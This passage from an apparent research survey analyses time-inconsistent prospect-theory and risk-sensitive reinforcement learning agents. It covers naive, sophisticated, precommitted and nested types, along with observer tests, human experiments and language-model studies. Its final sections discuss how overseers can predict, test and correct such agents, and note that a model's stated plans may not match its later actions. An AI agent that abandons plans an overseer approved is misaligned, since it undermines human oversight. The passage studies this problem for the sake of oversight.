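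Hu and Zhou conclude that stronger probability weighting makes time inconsistency more severe, so more repetitions are needed. This is plausible and fits the ten-round results of Hu and colleagues, but the two examples are weak evidence for it. They differ in α as well as γ, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of weighting. When Hu and Zhou instead start both gamblers from a strategy that stops half the time at every point, both need two repetitions.

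The bound of T − 1 counts repetitions of an exact calculation at every decision point. A learning agent updates only the states it visits and estimates their values from samples. In a five-round game, even an agent that always bets loses the first four rounds in only one episode out of sixteen. Once an agent stays out, it gets no new data about later decisions unless it explores, so some of its planned actions may remain out of date. These do no harm while it stays out, but if the sure amount in the small problem fell to 850, the agent would enter again and its old action at B would affect its results.

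An agent's choices can also swing back and forth before settling. Hu and Zhou show this for a task with an immediate cost and a later reward, where the inconsistency comes from impatience, not probability weighting. For some parameter values, the naive agent puts the task off until the deadline. Anticipating this delay, it plans to act at once at almost every time before the deadline. But once it expects to act soon anyway, it goes back to waiting. Stopping the learning between two repetitions could therefore leave the agent with a strategy that is neither its first nor its final one.

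People may learn more slowly than these models suggest. Barberis notes that gamblers might soon discover that they are tempted to abandon a plan, yet still believe they can resist next time.

### When continued learning makes an agent naive

Continued learning makes a prospect-theory agent naive when its later decisions adapt to a fresh valuation and its earlier decisions don't account for that change. In the small problem, this happens in the middle phase, before the estimates at the root reflect the change. The naivety becomes permanent if the designer freezes the part of the policy that decides whether to enter, or keeps training that part on old episodes in which the agent still played Risky.

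It can also happen in a task the agent performs only once. A robot on a single mission lasting several months may adapt to its situation at every stage, but it never returns to the start to make the first decision again, so what it learns at B comes too late to keep it from entering. The same robot could become sophisticated over many short missions if it also updated its first decision.

Some programs also use each update to compute a complete new plan from the current state, and assume that they will follow it. They stay naive however much they learn about the environment, because this corrects their estimates of the odds but not their wrong prediction of their own behaviour. Even if such a program learned the 25% and 80% chances in the small problem exactly, it would still enter, expecting to follow the plan worth 1,043.

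## What do methods that learn values state by state produce?

In the small problem, an agent that revalued one action at a time from its current state went through a naive phase, then settled on the sure 950. Many reinforcement learning algorithms work this way from the start. They store an estimate for every state and action, and update each one using the estimates for the states that follow. With a prospect-theory or other risk objective, and a task that has a deadline, such an algorithm naturally produces a sophisticated agent. Researchers who analysed these methods mostly describe that result as a failure, because they were looking for a precommitted agent.

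### A return distribution for every state and action

Standard methods such as Q-learning store one number for each state and action, the average return from there on. Distributional reinforcement learning stores the whole distribution of that return, written Z(s, a). After each step the program updates it by the rule

Z(s, a) ← R + Z(S′, A′)

where R is the reward, S′ the next state, and A′ the action the agent would take there. (In discounted tasks, a discount factor multiplies the last term.) For a fixed policy this is a Bellman equation. The CPT value has none, but the distribution from which one computes it does.

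When the aim is a high average return, A′ is the action with the highest mean. Since the program has the full distribution, it can just as easily rank actions by something else. The usual method is to choose, at every state, the action whose distribution scores best on the chosen risk measure. Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), trace this method to a 2018 paper by Will Dabney and colleagues. It needs only small changes to existing code, but Moghimi and Ku note that Dabney and colleagues did not analyse what kind of policy it produces.

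With the CPT value as the score, one backward sweep through the small problem selects Safe at B, by 3,000 to 2,430. Entering then scores only 872, so the rule selects the sure 950 at the root. A second sweep changes nothing. This is the sophisticated agent's policy, and it results from the term A′, which the program sets to the action it will choose at B, whether or not that action is best when evaluated from the root.

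The stored distribution covers only future rewards. This doesn't change how CVaR ranks the options, because the reward already collected shifts every option's CVaR by the same amount. With a CPT value, the program has to add the reward already collected to each possible return before scoring. Otherwise, the resulting policy is an equilibrium for a different criterion than intended, one that scores only future rewards.

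The rule also picks a single action, so in Lepel and Barakat's one-decision task it would always gamble and miss the better mixture of actions. It finds an equilibrium among policies that don't randomise.

### Zhou's three-state counterexample

Zhou and colleagues argue that this method optimises the wrong objective, and support this with a task in which the agent makes the same choice twice. Each time, it can either accept a certain −5 or take a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The objective is CVaR at level 0.1.

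| First choice | Second choice | Possible returns | Average of the worst tenth | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Gamble | 200 (81%), 90 (18%), −20 (1%) | 79 | 178 |
| Gamble | Take −5 | 95 (90%), −15 (10%) | −15 | 84 |
| Take −5 | Gamble | 95 (90%), −15 (10%) | −15 | 84 |
| Take −5 | Take −5 | −10 (100%) | −10 | −10 |

The figure 79 is (0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × 90) / 0.1. Zhou and colleagues print 7.9, which is the sum before dividing by 0.1. The error does not change the ranking, but it makes the rule's loss look much smaller than it is.

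The rule starts with the second choice. The worst tenth of outcomes from a single gamble is a loss of 10, so the rule selects the certain −5. Given that second choice, gambling first scores −15 and taking −5 first scores −10. The agent therefore takes −5 both times and loses 10 for certain, although a plan worth 79 was available.

The rule is clearly wrong as a search for the best plan from the start. Zhou and colleagues prove that it is not guaranteed to find that plan for risk measures other than the mean (or a linear function of it). But it correctly solves another problem, which is to find a policy the agent will still follow when it re-evaluates at each choice. By the second choice the agent has already received 100 or −10, and either amount shifts both options equally. An agent that re-evaluates there by the same criterion will take −5, whatever it had planned, so it should refuse the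 first gamble too. Taking −5 twice is the only equilibrium policy in this task, and the estimates settle on it after a single sweep.

This equilibrium is unattractive. The naive agent would gamble first, intending to gamble again, and then take −5. That is slightly worse by the agent's own measure (−15 against −10), but it earns 84 on average, while the sophisticated agent loses 10. In the small problem, the sophisticated agent had the highest mean of all the types, so the two examples don't show which type earns more in general.

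Zhou and colleagues' alternative, Trajectory Q-Learning, stores a distribution of the whole episode's return for each history. These histories include past states and actions but not past rewards, so after a first gamble the agent still treats the first reward as uncertain. Gambling again scores 79 and taking −5 scores −15, so the agent keeps to the best plan.

That works because only the rewards in this task are random. Zhou and colleagues mainly study tasks in which the next state is certain. But in the small problem, a history that includes B already shows how the draw turned out. An agent that scored the whole return given that history would still prefer Safe, so it would abandon the plan.

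### Neither of the usual targets

Lim and Malik used a pair of tasks to prove that the recipe does not, in general, converge to the best policy for either static CVaR, which is computed once on the whole return, or nested CVaR. Researchers usually have one of these two criteria in mind. The proof states its conditions in symbols, and a level of 0.2 with draws that succeed with probability 0.7 satisfies them.

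In one task, the agent chooses between a sure 0.05 and a lottery. The lottery pays 1 if its first draw succeeds. If that draw fails, a second draw pays 1 or nothing. The agent ends with nothing 9% of the time, so the worst fifth of returns averages (0.20 − 0.09)/0.20 = 0.55, and under the recipe the agent takes the lottery. A nested valuation starts from the second draw, where the worst fifth of returns is all zeros, so that draw is worth zero. This makes the first draw worth zero as well, and the agent takes the 0.05.

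In the other task, the first draw is compulsory. If it fails, the agent chooses between a second draw and a sure 0.05. Evaluated from the start, the best plan is to draw again, which is worth 0.55. But at the moment of choice, the worst fifth of the second draw's outcomes are all zero, so the recipe selects the sure 0.05. The resulting policy is worth only 0.05 from the start. The agent wouldn't need memory to follow the best plan, which is to draw whenever the choice comes up.

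The recipe misses the nested optimum in the lottery task and the static optimum in the compulsory task, but it finds the equilibrium in both. The lottery task has only one decision, so every type that values the whole return agrees there. In the compulsory task, a sophisticated agent predicts that it will take the 0.05, and does. "Neither static nor nested" is what one would expect of a method that finds the equilibrium, even though nobody designed it to.

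Lim and Malik changed the rule to get the static optimum. Their agent picks its first action by CVaR and stores the level-0.2 quantile of that action's distribution as a threshold. It then subtracts each reward from the threshold, and from the second step on it chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the threshold. In the compulsory task the threshold is 1. Drawing again has an expected shortfall of 0.3 and taking the sure 0.05 has a shortfall of 0.95, so the agent draws again as planned.

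Lim and Malik's method turns a state-by-state learner into a precommitted agent, and it achieved better CVaR than the standard method on synthetic and real data. They show that, under certain conditions, their update leaves the best policy's distributions unchanged once the program has learned them, but whether it learns them from an arbitrary start is an open question. The result also covers only tasks where some best policy depends on the current state alone.

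### Aiming at the equilibrium

Lesmana and Pun designed backward policy iteration to find the equilibrium. The method treats the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. It starts at the last step and chooses the best action in each state. It then works back to the first step, evaluating each action on the assumption that the agent will follow the revised policy afterward.

For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Lesmana and Pun prove that the procedure stops after finitely many revisions and that the policy it stops at is an equilibrium. Ordinary policy iteration never lowers the value of any state, but here the switch from Risky to Safe raises the value of B and lowers the value of entering. They therefore compare policies roughly by the latest step at which their values differ, so an improvement at that step counts as progress even if earlier values fall.

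The guarantee should carry over to prospect theory if there are finitely many possible returns and the policies don't randomise. Their criterion is an expected sum of rewards, which may depend on when and where the agent evaluates them, plus a nonlinear function of the expected final state. It covers hyperbolic discounting and the trade-off between mean and variance. They cite probability weighting as one of their motives, but the formula doesn't obviously include it. However, with finitely many possible returns, a designer can write the final state as a list with a 1 for the return obtained and a 0 for every other. The expectation of that list is the list of probabilities, and the CPT value is a nonlinear function of it.

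An exact sweep is infeasible in large tasks. Lesmana and Pun derived sampled versions that resemble Q-learning and a common method for continuous actions, and tried them on a portfolio problem that balances mean against variance. This tested the training method, but not how a CPT agent trained this way behaves.

### Loops, endless tasks and approximation

Working backwards requires a last decision to start from. If a task can revisit a state, the program has to choose an action there using a distribution of returns that already depends on that action.

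Suppose the agent can take a sure 100 and stop, or play a round. A round wins 660 with probability 0.05, ends the task with nothing with probability 0.75, and otherwise brings the agent back to the same choice. As before, utility is linear and γ is 0.61. If the agent expects to take the 100 on coming back, playing has a CPT value of 102.8, so it plays. The next update therefore assumes that the agent will play again if it comes back. Playing now leads to 660 with probability 0.06 and 100 with probability 0.04, which has a CPT value of 99.5, so the agent stops. The update after that returns the value of playing to 102.8, and the agent keeps switching between playing and stopping forever.

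With a deadline, the same alternation is an equilibrium if the policy can observe how many rounds remain. The agent plays with one round left, stops with two, plays with three, and so on. Without a deadline, neither always playing nor always stopping at this state is an equilibrium. An agent that always stops would do better to play once, and one that always plays, at a value of 97.3, would do better to stop. The objective therefore causes the learner to flip back and forth, though a designer might blame the learning rate.

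Endless tasks raise a different problem for the precommitted agent, because the threshold method of Bäuerle and Ott gives it no signal until the end, when the method counts the shortfall. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) shows that among bounded value functions, which practical programs use, the only stable solution is zero everywhere, which gives the agent no guidance on how to act. Their method instead rewards the agent at every step for the change in its shortfall. Each update then shrinks the error by at least the discount factor, so the estimates converge. The program approximates the running total on a grid, and a single run yields policies for every risk level.

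So learning values state by state doesn't by itself make an agent sophisticated. Muni and colleagues' agent learns this way but is precommitted, because once the threshold is fixed, its stored values are those of an expected-utility problem. The sophisticated result comes from applying the risk measure afresh at each state.

Approximating the return distributions introduces further errors. Lim and Malik's program represents each distribution by N quantiles, the lowest at 0.5/N and the highest at 1 − 0.5/N. With 32 quantiles the highest is at about 0.984, so the representation omits a prize of 10,000 with probability 0.01, which has a CPT value of about 553. The weighting function is steepest at the ends, so errors there affect a CPT agent most, and that is also where the representation is coarsest. Neural networks also share parameters across states, so correcting the estimate at B can change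 the one at the root, and the guarantees for exact calculation no longer apply.

### Nested valuations

A nested valuation passes back a single number from each state, rather than a distribution as the distributional rule does. At B, Risky is worth 2,430, and the nested valuation then treats B as if it paid that amount for certain. From the root, "enter, then Risky" is therefore worth 2,430 × w(0.25) ≈ 706 instead of 1,043. "Enter, then Safe" stays at 872 because Safe carries no risk at B.

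The nested agent plays Safe at B and takes the 950 at the root, as the sophisticated agent does. The two behave differently if Safe is removed. Risky is then the only option at B, so entering gives a 0.2 chance of 4,000. The precommitted, naive and sophisticated agents all value entering at 1,043 and enter, while the nested agent values it at 706 and takes the 950.

This makes nesting a fourth outcome. The agent never wants to abandon its plan, because raising the value at B always raises the value at the root, so the action that is best on arrival was also best in the plan. But its objective differs from the CPT value of the whole return and depends on how many stages the risk is divided into. Suppose a prize of 1,000 requires ten steps in a row to succeed, each with probability 0.95. The mean is 599, and the CPT value of the whole return is about 473. Nesting applies the weight w(0.95)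 ≈ 0.79 at each of the ten steps, which reduces the value to about 99. If a designer models the same task as five longer steps, the agent values it differently.

Lin's *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2013) proposes using the theory to measure the performance of systems that people use. Its measures have a nested form, which Prashanth and colleagues later contrasted with their own. Borkar and Chandak's *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning* (2021) applies prospect theory's distortion within each Q-learning update.

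Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, wanted agents that act more as a human user would, and that learn without a model of the environment. They describe their objective as the usual chain of expectations with a CPT value in place of each one. Their equations do something milder. The CPT value covers the random cost of the present step, while an ordinary average covers the next state. In the small problem, with costs turned into rewards and no discounting, this gives:

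| Valuation | "Enter, then Safe" | "Enter, then Risky" |
|---|---|---|
| CPT value of the whole return | 872 | 1,043 |
| Nested CPT value | 872 | 706 |
| Ramasubramanian and colleagues, Risky's draw modelled as a random reward | 750 | 607 |
| Ramasubramanian and colleagues, Risky's draw modelled as a move to a winning or losing state | 750 | 800 |

In the last row, every chance event is a change of state, so the weighting function has no effect and the agent plays Risky at B for the same reason as an agent that maximises the mean. The agent's choice between Safe and Risky therefore depends on how the designer divides the gamble into states, even though the gamble itself is the same.

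Ramasubramanian and colleagues also prove that their update is a contraction, meaning that repeated updates converge, if the utilities are invertible and differentiable and their slopes do not increase. These conditions seem too weak, because they allow a utility that is a straight line with slope 2.25 for losses. The update treats each utility as if it were an amount of money, so it applies loss aversion again at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra unit of certain future loss becomes 2.25 × 0.9 ≈ 2.03 units one step earlier, and in a loop the values grow without limit. A bound on the slope would repair the proof, but it would exclude the standard λ of 2.25 in most long tasks.

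They tested two learning algorithms on tasks where the agent must reach a target while avoiding obstacles, and judged the behaviour to be more like a person's than that of an agent trained on expected cost. Given the equations, this is evidence for distorting immediate costs, but little evidence about nesting.

### What nesting does to behaviour

The clearest comparisons use CVaR. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) simulates an agent that crosses a grid with a lava pit along the bottom row and sometimes slips. With nested CVaR, the agent goes straight up to the top row, across, and down again. The precommitted agent passes closer to the pit at first and then keeps further away, because surviving the early danger makes it more cautious. An agent that applies CVaR afresh to the whole remaining distribution, as in distributional reinforcement learning,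 is less cautious than the nested agent and does not become more careful towards the end.

Extra stages can also reverse the sign of a nested value. In another of their tasks, each stage pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Adding stages makes the task more attractive to an agent that evaluates the distribution of the total, because a long run of losses is unlikely. For a strongly risk-averse nested agent, each stage has a negative value on its own, so every added stage lowers the value of the whole task.

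Nested CVaR is sometimes less cautious than static CVaR. In Gagne and Dayan's last task, a reward of 1 lies at the end of a path, and each step has a 5% chance of ending the episode. At level 0.1, nesting raises each 5% chance to 50%, so the value two steps from the reward is 0.25. The static CVaR from the same state is only 0.025, because 9.75% of episodes end with nothing and make up nearly all of the worst tenth. Lim and Malik also note, in general terms, that nested CVaR can be too optimistic as well as too conservative.

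Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, measured the consequences for a planner that decides whether to investigate before it acts. The planner scores each prospect by a mixture of the mean (weight 1 − μ) and the average of the worst outcomes (weight μ). One version averages the scores of the situations an investigation could lead to. The nested version applies the mixture again to those scores.

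The averaging and nested versions can choose different actions in the same problem. In one example, acting yields 1 if the situation is safe, which has probability 0.9, and −1 otherwise, while waiting yields 0. Running a test first reduces the reward by 0.02. The test gives a calm reading with probability 0.9 if the situation is safe and 0.5 if not, and otherwise gives an alarm. With μ = 0.5 and the worst fifth as the tail, acting at once scores 0.40. Acting after a calm reading scores 0.651, and the planner waits after an alarm. Under the averaging version, the test is worth 0.54, so the planner runs it. The nested version also counts the alarm itself as a bad outcome, which lowers the test's value to 0.358, so the planner acts at once.

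In this case, the nested planner's choice not to test first is also the best choice from the start, even though it seems to ignore useful information. Applying the same mixture to the payoffs of the whole episode gives testing first a score of only 0.26. The test halves the chance of a loss, but its alarms replace so many wins with zeros that the worst fifth of outcomes gets worse.

Sengupta then ran both versions on 300 random problems with a rare bad state, a bold action that loses heavily there, a hedge, and some costly sensors. The results depend strongly on the settings:

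| Weight on the tail (μ) | Effect of nesting, compared with averaging |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | Worst tenth of outcomes worse by about 0.10; large losses a third more frequent |
| 0.5, worst fifth | No detectable change in the tail or the mean |
| 0.5, worst twentieth | Tail better by 0.024 looking one step ahead and 0.040 looking two; mean lower by 0.027 and 0.037 |
| 1, worst twentieth | The planner always waits |

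In the third row, the gain in the tail comes with a loss of about the same size in the mean, and at one step ahead the gain's confidence interval reaches down to zero. The first row is more worrying. A mildly risk-averse nested planner penalizes the spread of good and bad news that a sensor creates, so it checks less often and takes the bold action without protection. It never has reason to change its plan later, but the plan exposes it to more of the losses that the risk term was meant to prevent. These are small synthetic problems, and the risk measure isn't prospect theory, but no comparable test of a nested CPT planner seems to exist.

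Research on language-model training has also considered nested risk. People who compare two answers judge each answer as a whole, so the program gets no reward for individual steps. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, showed that an algorithm can still optimise either a nested or a static risk measure from such comparisons, if its policy can depend on the whole history. For both measures, the average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero as training continues. The designer can therefore choose between them, and Zhao and colleagues describe nested measures as easier to compute but harder to interpret.

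Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. Their derivation starts from a nested measure such as CVaR, but the final training loss sums a separate risk term for each token that penalises drift from a reference model. In their experiments with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the method usually reduced drift while predicting human preferences at least as well as competing methods. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of answer quality, one version had a length-corrected win rate of 55.7%, compared with 50.2% for KTO and 44.7% for Direct Preference Optimization.

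The risk in these tests is drift from the reference model, and the only chance events between tokens are the model's own random choices. The tests have no equivalent of the draw before B, where an outside chance event resolves part of the uncertainty and the agent then has to choose again.

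## How can an observer tell which type an agent is?

In the small problem, an agent that enters and plays Risky at B behaves like the precommitted agent, and one that enters and plays Safe behaves like the naive agent. An observer who sees only this problem can't tell whether an agent that takes the sure 950 is sophisticated. The nested agent also takes the 950, and so does an agent that maximises its average return, because entering would earn it only 800 on average.

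Even the first two patterns identify a type only if the observer already knows the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing with at least 3,000. Entering and playing Safe gives it a 25% chance of that, while entering and playing Risky gives it 20%. So it enters and plays Safe, as it planned, and looks like the naive agent. An expected-utility agent with the utility x^1.2 enters and plays Risky without its preferences changing.

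Watching is also slow, because the precommitted and naive agents differ only at B. The observer must watch 11 episodes in which the agent enters to have a 95% chance of seeing B at least once.

### Tests that separate the candidates

An observer can compare an agent's stated plan with what it later does. At the root, the observer asks what the agent will do at B. The precommitted and naive agents both answer Risky, but the naive agent then plays Safe. The agent that only wants 3,000 answers Safe and plays Safe. This test requires a plan the observer can read. A program that searches for a plan at every step can log it, but a frozen network stores only a rule for choosing actions, so the observer has to show it B to find out what it would do there.

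**The observer can start the agent at B** in some episodes and let it arrive there through the draw in others, removing the 950 if the agent would otherwise never enter. A frozen policy trained from the root plays Risky in both cases. An agent that plans once at the start of each episode plays Safe when it starts at B and Risky when it arrives through the draw. A naive replanner plays Safe in both cases.

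The observer needs to control the environment for this test but doesn't need to see inside the agent. If the policy observes the time step, it should see the same one whether it reaches B or starts there. Otherwise, starting at B may be a situation that training never covered. A reference point that adjusts slowly can also complicate the test. Cubitt and colleagues describe a model of game-show contestants in which such a reference point makes people take more risk after surviving a draw than if they had faced the same choice at the start. An agent that replans with such a reference point could look as if it were following an earlier plan.

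The observer can offer a **binding commitment** by adding a free option at the root to enter with Risky locked in. The sophisticated agent accepts because it values this option at 1,043. The expected-return maximiser still takes the 950, and so does the nested agent, which values the locked option at 706 as long as the two draws remain separate stages.

The precommitted and naive agents enter with or without the lock. Making the prize slightly smaller for agents that use the lock shows whether an agent expects to need it. If the lock cuts the prize from 4,000 to 3,900, the sophisticated agent still uses it, as it would for any prize above about 3,643. The naive agent declines the lock because it expects to play Risky anyway, but then plays Safe. Gagne and Dayan suggest a similar test for people, who could buy insurance at the outset against unlucky moves in a gridworld.

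The agent must be able to evaluate an option it has not seen before. A planner can do this, but a frozen policy usually has to be retrained with the option included, and the result then reflects the training procedure more than the original policy.

The observer can keep the agent at B and change the total reward it has collected. This test needs a curved utility, because with the example's linear utility, an agent that re-evaluates at B plays Safe at every total. With the median exponent of 0.88, that agent still plays Safe at a total of 0. If it is 4,000 down, Safe leaves it 1,000 down, while Risky gives it an 80% chance of breaking even. The weighted losses are about 982 for Safe and 855 for Risky, so it switches to Risky.

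An agent that ignores its total, or resets its reference point at B, plays Safe in both cases. The expected-return maximiser plays Risky in both. To run this test, the observer must be able to edit the total the agent receives. The test doesn't separate naive from sophisticated agents, because they choose the same action at the last decision, but it can show whether a shifting reference point might have caused an agent to break its plan.

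The table gives the predictions for the original example, with linear utility and a total of 0.

| Agent | Left alone | Started at B | Brought to B by the draw | Offered Risky locked in, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy that found the best plan | Enters, Risky | Risky | Risky | Enters either way |
| Plans once per episode | Enters, Risky | Safe | Risky | Enters either way |
| Naive replanner | Enters, Safe | Safe | Safe | Enters either way |
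| Sophisticated | Takes 950 | Safe | Safe | Accepts and enters |
| Nested CPT valuation | Takes 950 | Safe | Safe | Takes 950 |
| Expected-return maximiser | Takes 950 | Risky | Risky | Takes 950 |
| Frozen policy stuck on the 950 | Takes 950 | Risky | Risky | Depends on retraining |

If the expected-return maximiser is also a frozen policy, no test of its actions in this problem can distinguish it from the CPT policy that got stuck on the 950. The designer trained the two differently, so the observer needs the training records to tell them apart.

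### Results from people

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave 50 students problems with the same structure. In one, entering gave a 25% chance of reaching a choice between a sure £30 and an 80% chance of £50. Students who chose not to enter got a slightly better version of "enter, then Safe" instead of a sure sum.

This kind of exit helps resolve the ambiguity of the 950 exit. Suppose the small problem offered a 25% chance of 3,100 instead. The sophisticated agent would take it, because it values that chance at 901 and entering at 872. The expected-return maximiser would enter, because entering has an expected return of 800 and the exit has one of 775. The maximiser would then look precommitted, so the observer needs to try both exits.

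In Hey and Lotito's experiment, each student bid for 12 problems in an auction and made choices in all of them. Hey and Lotito fixed the draws so that they could observe the later choices, which they admit was a deception. Because they note that people asked the same question twice give different answers roughly 25–35% of the time, they did not infer a student's type from single choices. They fitted a model of each type to all of the student's answers, allowing for errors and estimating the student's utility and weighting functions. The naive or the precommitted model fitted most students best, with slightly more students naive, and very few were sophisticated. The method cannot identify the type of someone whose preferences follow expected utility, because all the types then act alike. Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, put such people in a separate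 category.

The large precommitted group is hard to reconcile with Cubitt and colleagues' experiment, in which people who survived a draw took no more risk than people who chose at once. A third group had to survive six draws, with the same overall chance of 25%. Of its 46 survivors, 52% took the risk, again a slightly smaller share than among those who chose at once. Only 4 of the 144 people who made a choice mentioned earlier events when explaining it. Part of the disagreement may arise because Hey and Lotito's method always picks a best-fitting type, even when it fits only slightly better than the next.

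*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* also provides evidence on commitment in humans, from brokerage records and experiments. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and stop after losses, but they sold winners early and chased losses. More of them accepted the risk when they could bind themselves to their plan. A fully naive person would have accepted it either way, so the increase suggests some people foresaw they would not keep to the plan without commitment.

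### Inferring the type and the preferences together

An observer who cannot run these tests can try to infer the type from ordinary behaviour, but must infer the agent's preferences at the same time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that infers both for agents whose inconsistency comes from impatience. The modelled agent multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd) and usually picks the action with the highest expected utility.

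The sophisticated version of this agent takes into account that it will value each reward more as the reward gets closer, while the naive version does not. The observer starts with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and types, and uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain the agent's path.

In one gridworld, an agent looks for somewhere to eat. One path heads for a vegetarian café but ends at a doughnut shop next to the route, although an identical shop was closer to the start. Under the model, an agent that takes this path is either very erratic or naive. If it is naive, it must prefer the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. Another path reaches the café by a long detour that avoids the doughnut shop next to the direct route. This suggests a sophisticated agent, unless the agent was heading for a noodle shop that it didn't know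 was closed.

In the most useful case, the agent eats doughnuts in two episodes and goes to the café in one. The model, which allows for time inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café visit as noise. Assuming the wrong type can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

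Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements. When 120 people knew that the agent was well informed and had chosen the café before, they rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of one path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the other. In the three-episode case, 54% of 50 people thought the agent preferred the café. This is weak support, because the reported margin of 7 points either way includes an even split. The experiments tested the model against human intuition, so they cannot show that it recovers an agent's true preferences.

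An observer can easily make the same mistake at B. An observer who assumes the agent is consistent will see "enter, then Safe" and conclude that it values 4,000 hardly more than 3,000. An agent with those values would lock in Safe if it had to choose at the root, whereas the naive agent would lock in Risky.

More data from the same environment may not help. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied noisy versions of the types under non-exponential discounting. They proved that even if the observer knows the type and has unlimited data, different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. In nearly every environment, some of these reward functions would lead to different behaviour if the agent discounted the future differently. An observer could therefore predict an inconsistent agent's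 behaviour perfectly and still not know what it would do if it became consistent. Skalse and Abate leave prospect theory for future work, but the agent that only wants 3,000 shows that a similar ambiguity arises there.

Leaving risk attitudes out of the model can also mislead the observer. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a two-stage task. A model without risk aversion made many of them appear to learn slowly or simply repeat earlier choices. Part of what looked like habit was reluctance to try a less familiar option.

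### When one type looks like another

A frozen policy can behave like a sophisticated agent because of where its training episodes began. Suppose some episodes begin at B, the designer averages the separate CPT values for each start, and the policy's choice at B cannot depend on how B was reached. Once more than about 14% of episodes begin at B, the best deterministic policy takes the 950 at the root and plays Safe at B. The sophisticated agent makes the same choices, although the policy never forecasts anything. An observer would have to know where the training episodes began to tell the two apart.

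Randomisation also makes the type harder to identify. The best precommitted policy in the small problem takes the 950 in about one episode in ten, so seeing an agent take it once does not rule out precommitment. The observer needs to watch both decisions over repeated runs.

An agent may also fall between naive and sophisticated. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) analyses agents that know they are biased towards the present but misjudge how strongly. The equivalent in the small problem is an agent that misjudges its γ at B. If it expects a γ above about 0.84, it predicts that it will choose Risky, so it enters. With any lower estimate, it predicts Safe and takes the 950, even if the estimate is well above the true 0.61. One choice at the root therefore cannot show how accurate the agent's estimate is.

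Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that, in their tasks, which have no chance events, a sophisticated agent never starts a task and then gives up halfway, while a naive one may. When there is risk, stopping after a loss may be part of the original plan, so the observer has to know the plan before treating an early exit as a sign of naivety.

Finally, the types may behave differently only within a narrow range of parameter values. In the gridworld that Gagne and Dayan used to compare fixed and updated CVaR levels, a nested agent quits from the start at a level of 0.18, while the other two do not. At much higher or lower levels, all three mostly behave alike. A test therefore has to use values at which the types under consideration should behave differently.

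### Tests of language-model agents

No published study seems to have run the root-and-B tests on a language model or on an agent trained on CPT returns. Recent work on language models covers related questions and shows some ways such a test could go wrong.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) comes closest to testing long-run consistency. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a reward of 1 and stop, or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end. Agents claimed early in 14,025 of 84,540 runs across eight models, about one in six. Most of these agents had waited at least one step first, which looks like giving up partway. But Bogdanov and colleagues gave some agents personas, such as a child who craves marshmallows, and the analysis does not compare each claim with a plan the agent had stated at the start. The rewards were also certain,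 so probability weighting cannot explain the early claims. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are far weaker than current ones.

Gambling experiments are closer to prospect theory. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had six models play slot machines. After a loss, the models sometimes set a new goal of winning the money back and raised their bets sharply. This resembles the naive gambler in Barberis's casino, who keeps playing when behind. But the experimenter would have to record a model's plan before the loss to show that the model was naive.

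A stated plan may be unreliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's answers about its own tendencies predicted its behaviour less well (0.24) than other models' answers about themselves did (0.35). A plan for one specific choice may be more accurate than a general self-description, but the observer should still check it against what the model does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how language models played three social dilemmas. A model of preferences and decision errors fitted to one game helped predict play in the others.

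Changing the form of the question can also cause a preference reversal unrelated to time. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* found, in 25,920 calls to four models, that the models often chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. An observer who asked for prices at the root and choices at B might mistake this reversal for a broken plan. Impatience measured from single questions is no substitute either, because *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that small models' discount rates varied widely from trial to trial.

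A fair test would therefore use the same choice format throughout. The experimenter would ask for a complete plan at the root, let the model choose again after the draw, and present B by itself in a new conversation. If the model takes the 950, the experimenter should then offer it the locked version of Risky. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 language models and found that reasoning models tend to maximise expected payoff. Such a model would take the 950 because it has the highest mean, and would refuse the locked version.

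## What does each type mean for oversight?

An overseer is a person or monitoring program that tests an agent, approves its plans, and interrupts or corrects it. These tasks all depend on predicting what the agent will do next, and the agent's type determines which evidence can support the prediction. No published experiment seems to have tested oversight of agents trained on CPT returns, so conclusions about them must rely on arithmetic on the small problem or theorems about other objectives. The few relevant measurements come from agents trained without probability weighting.

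### Precommitted agents are easy to test, but their plans age

A frozen policy behaves in deployment as it did in testing, provided that episodes start and unfold in the same way. The overseer can also place the policy at B and see it play Risky, without waiting for the draw to take it there.

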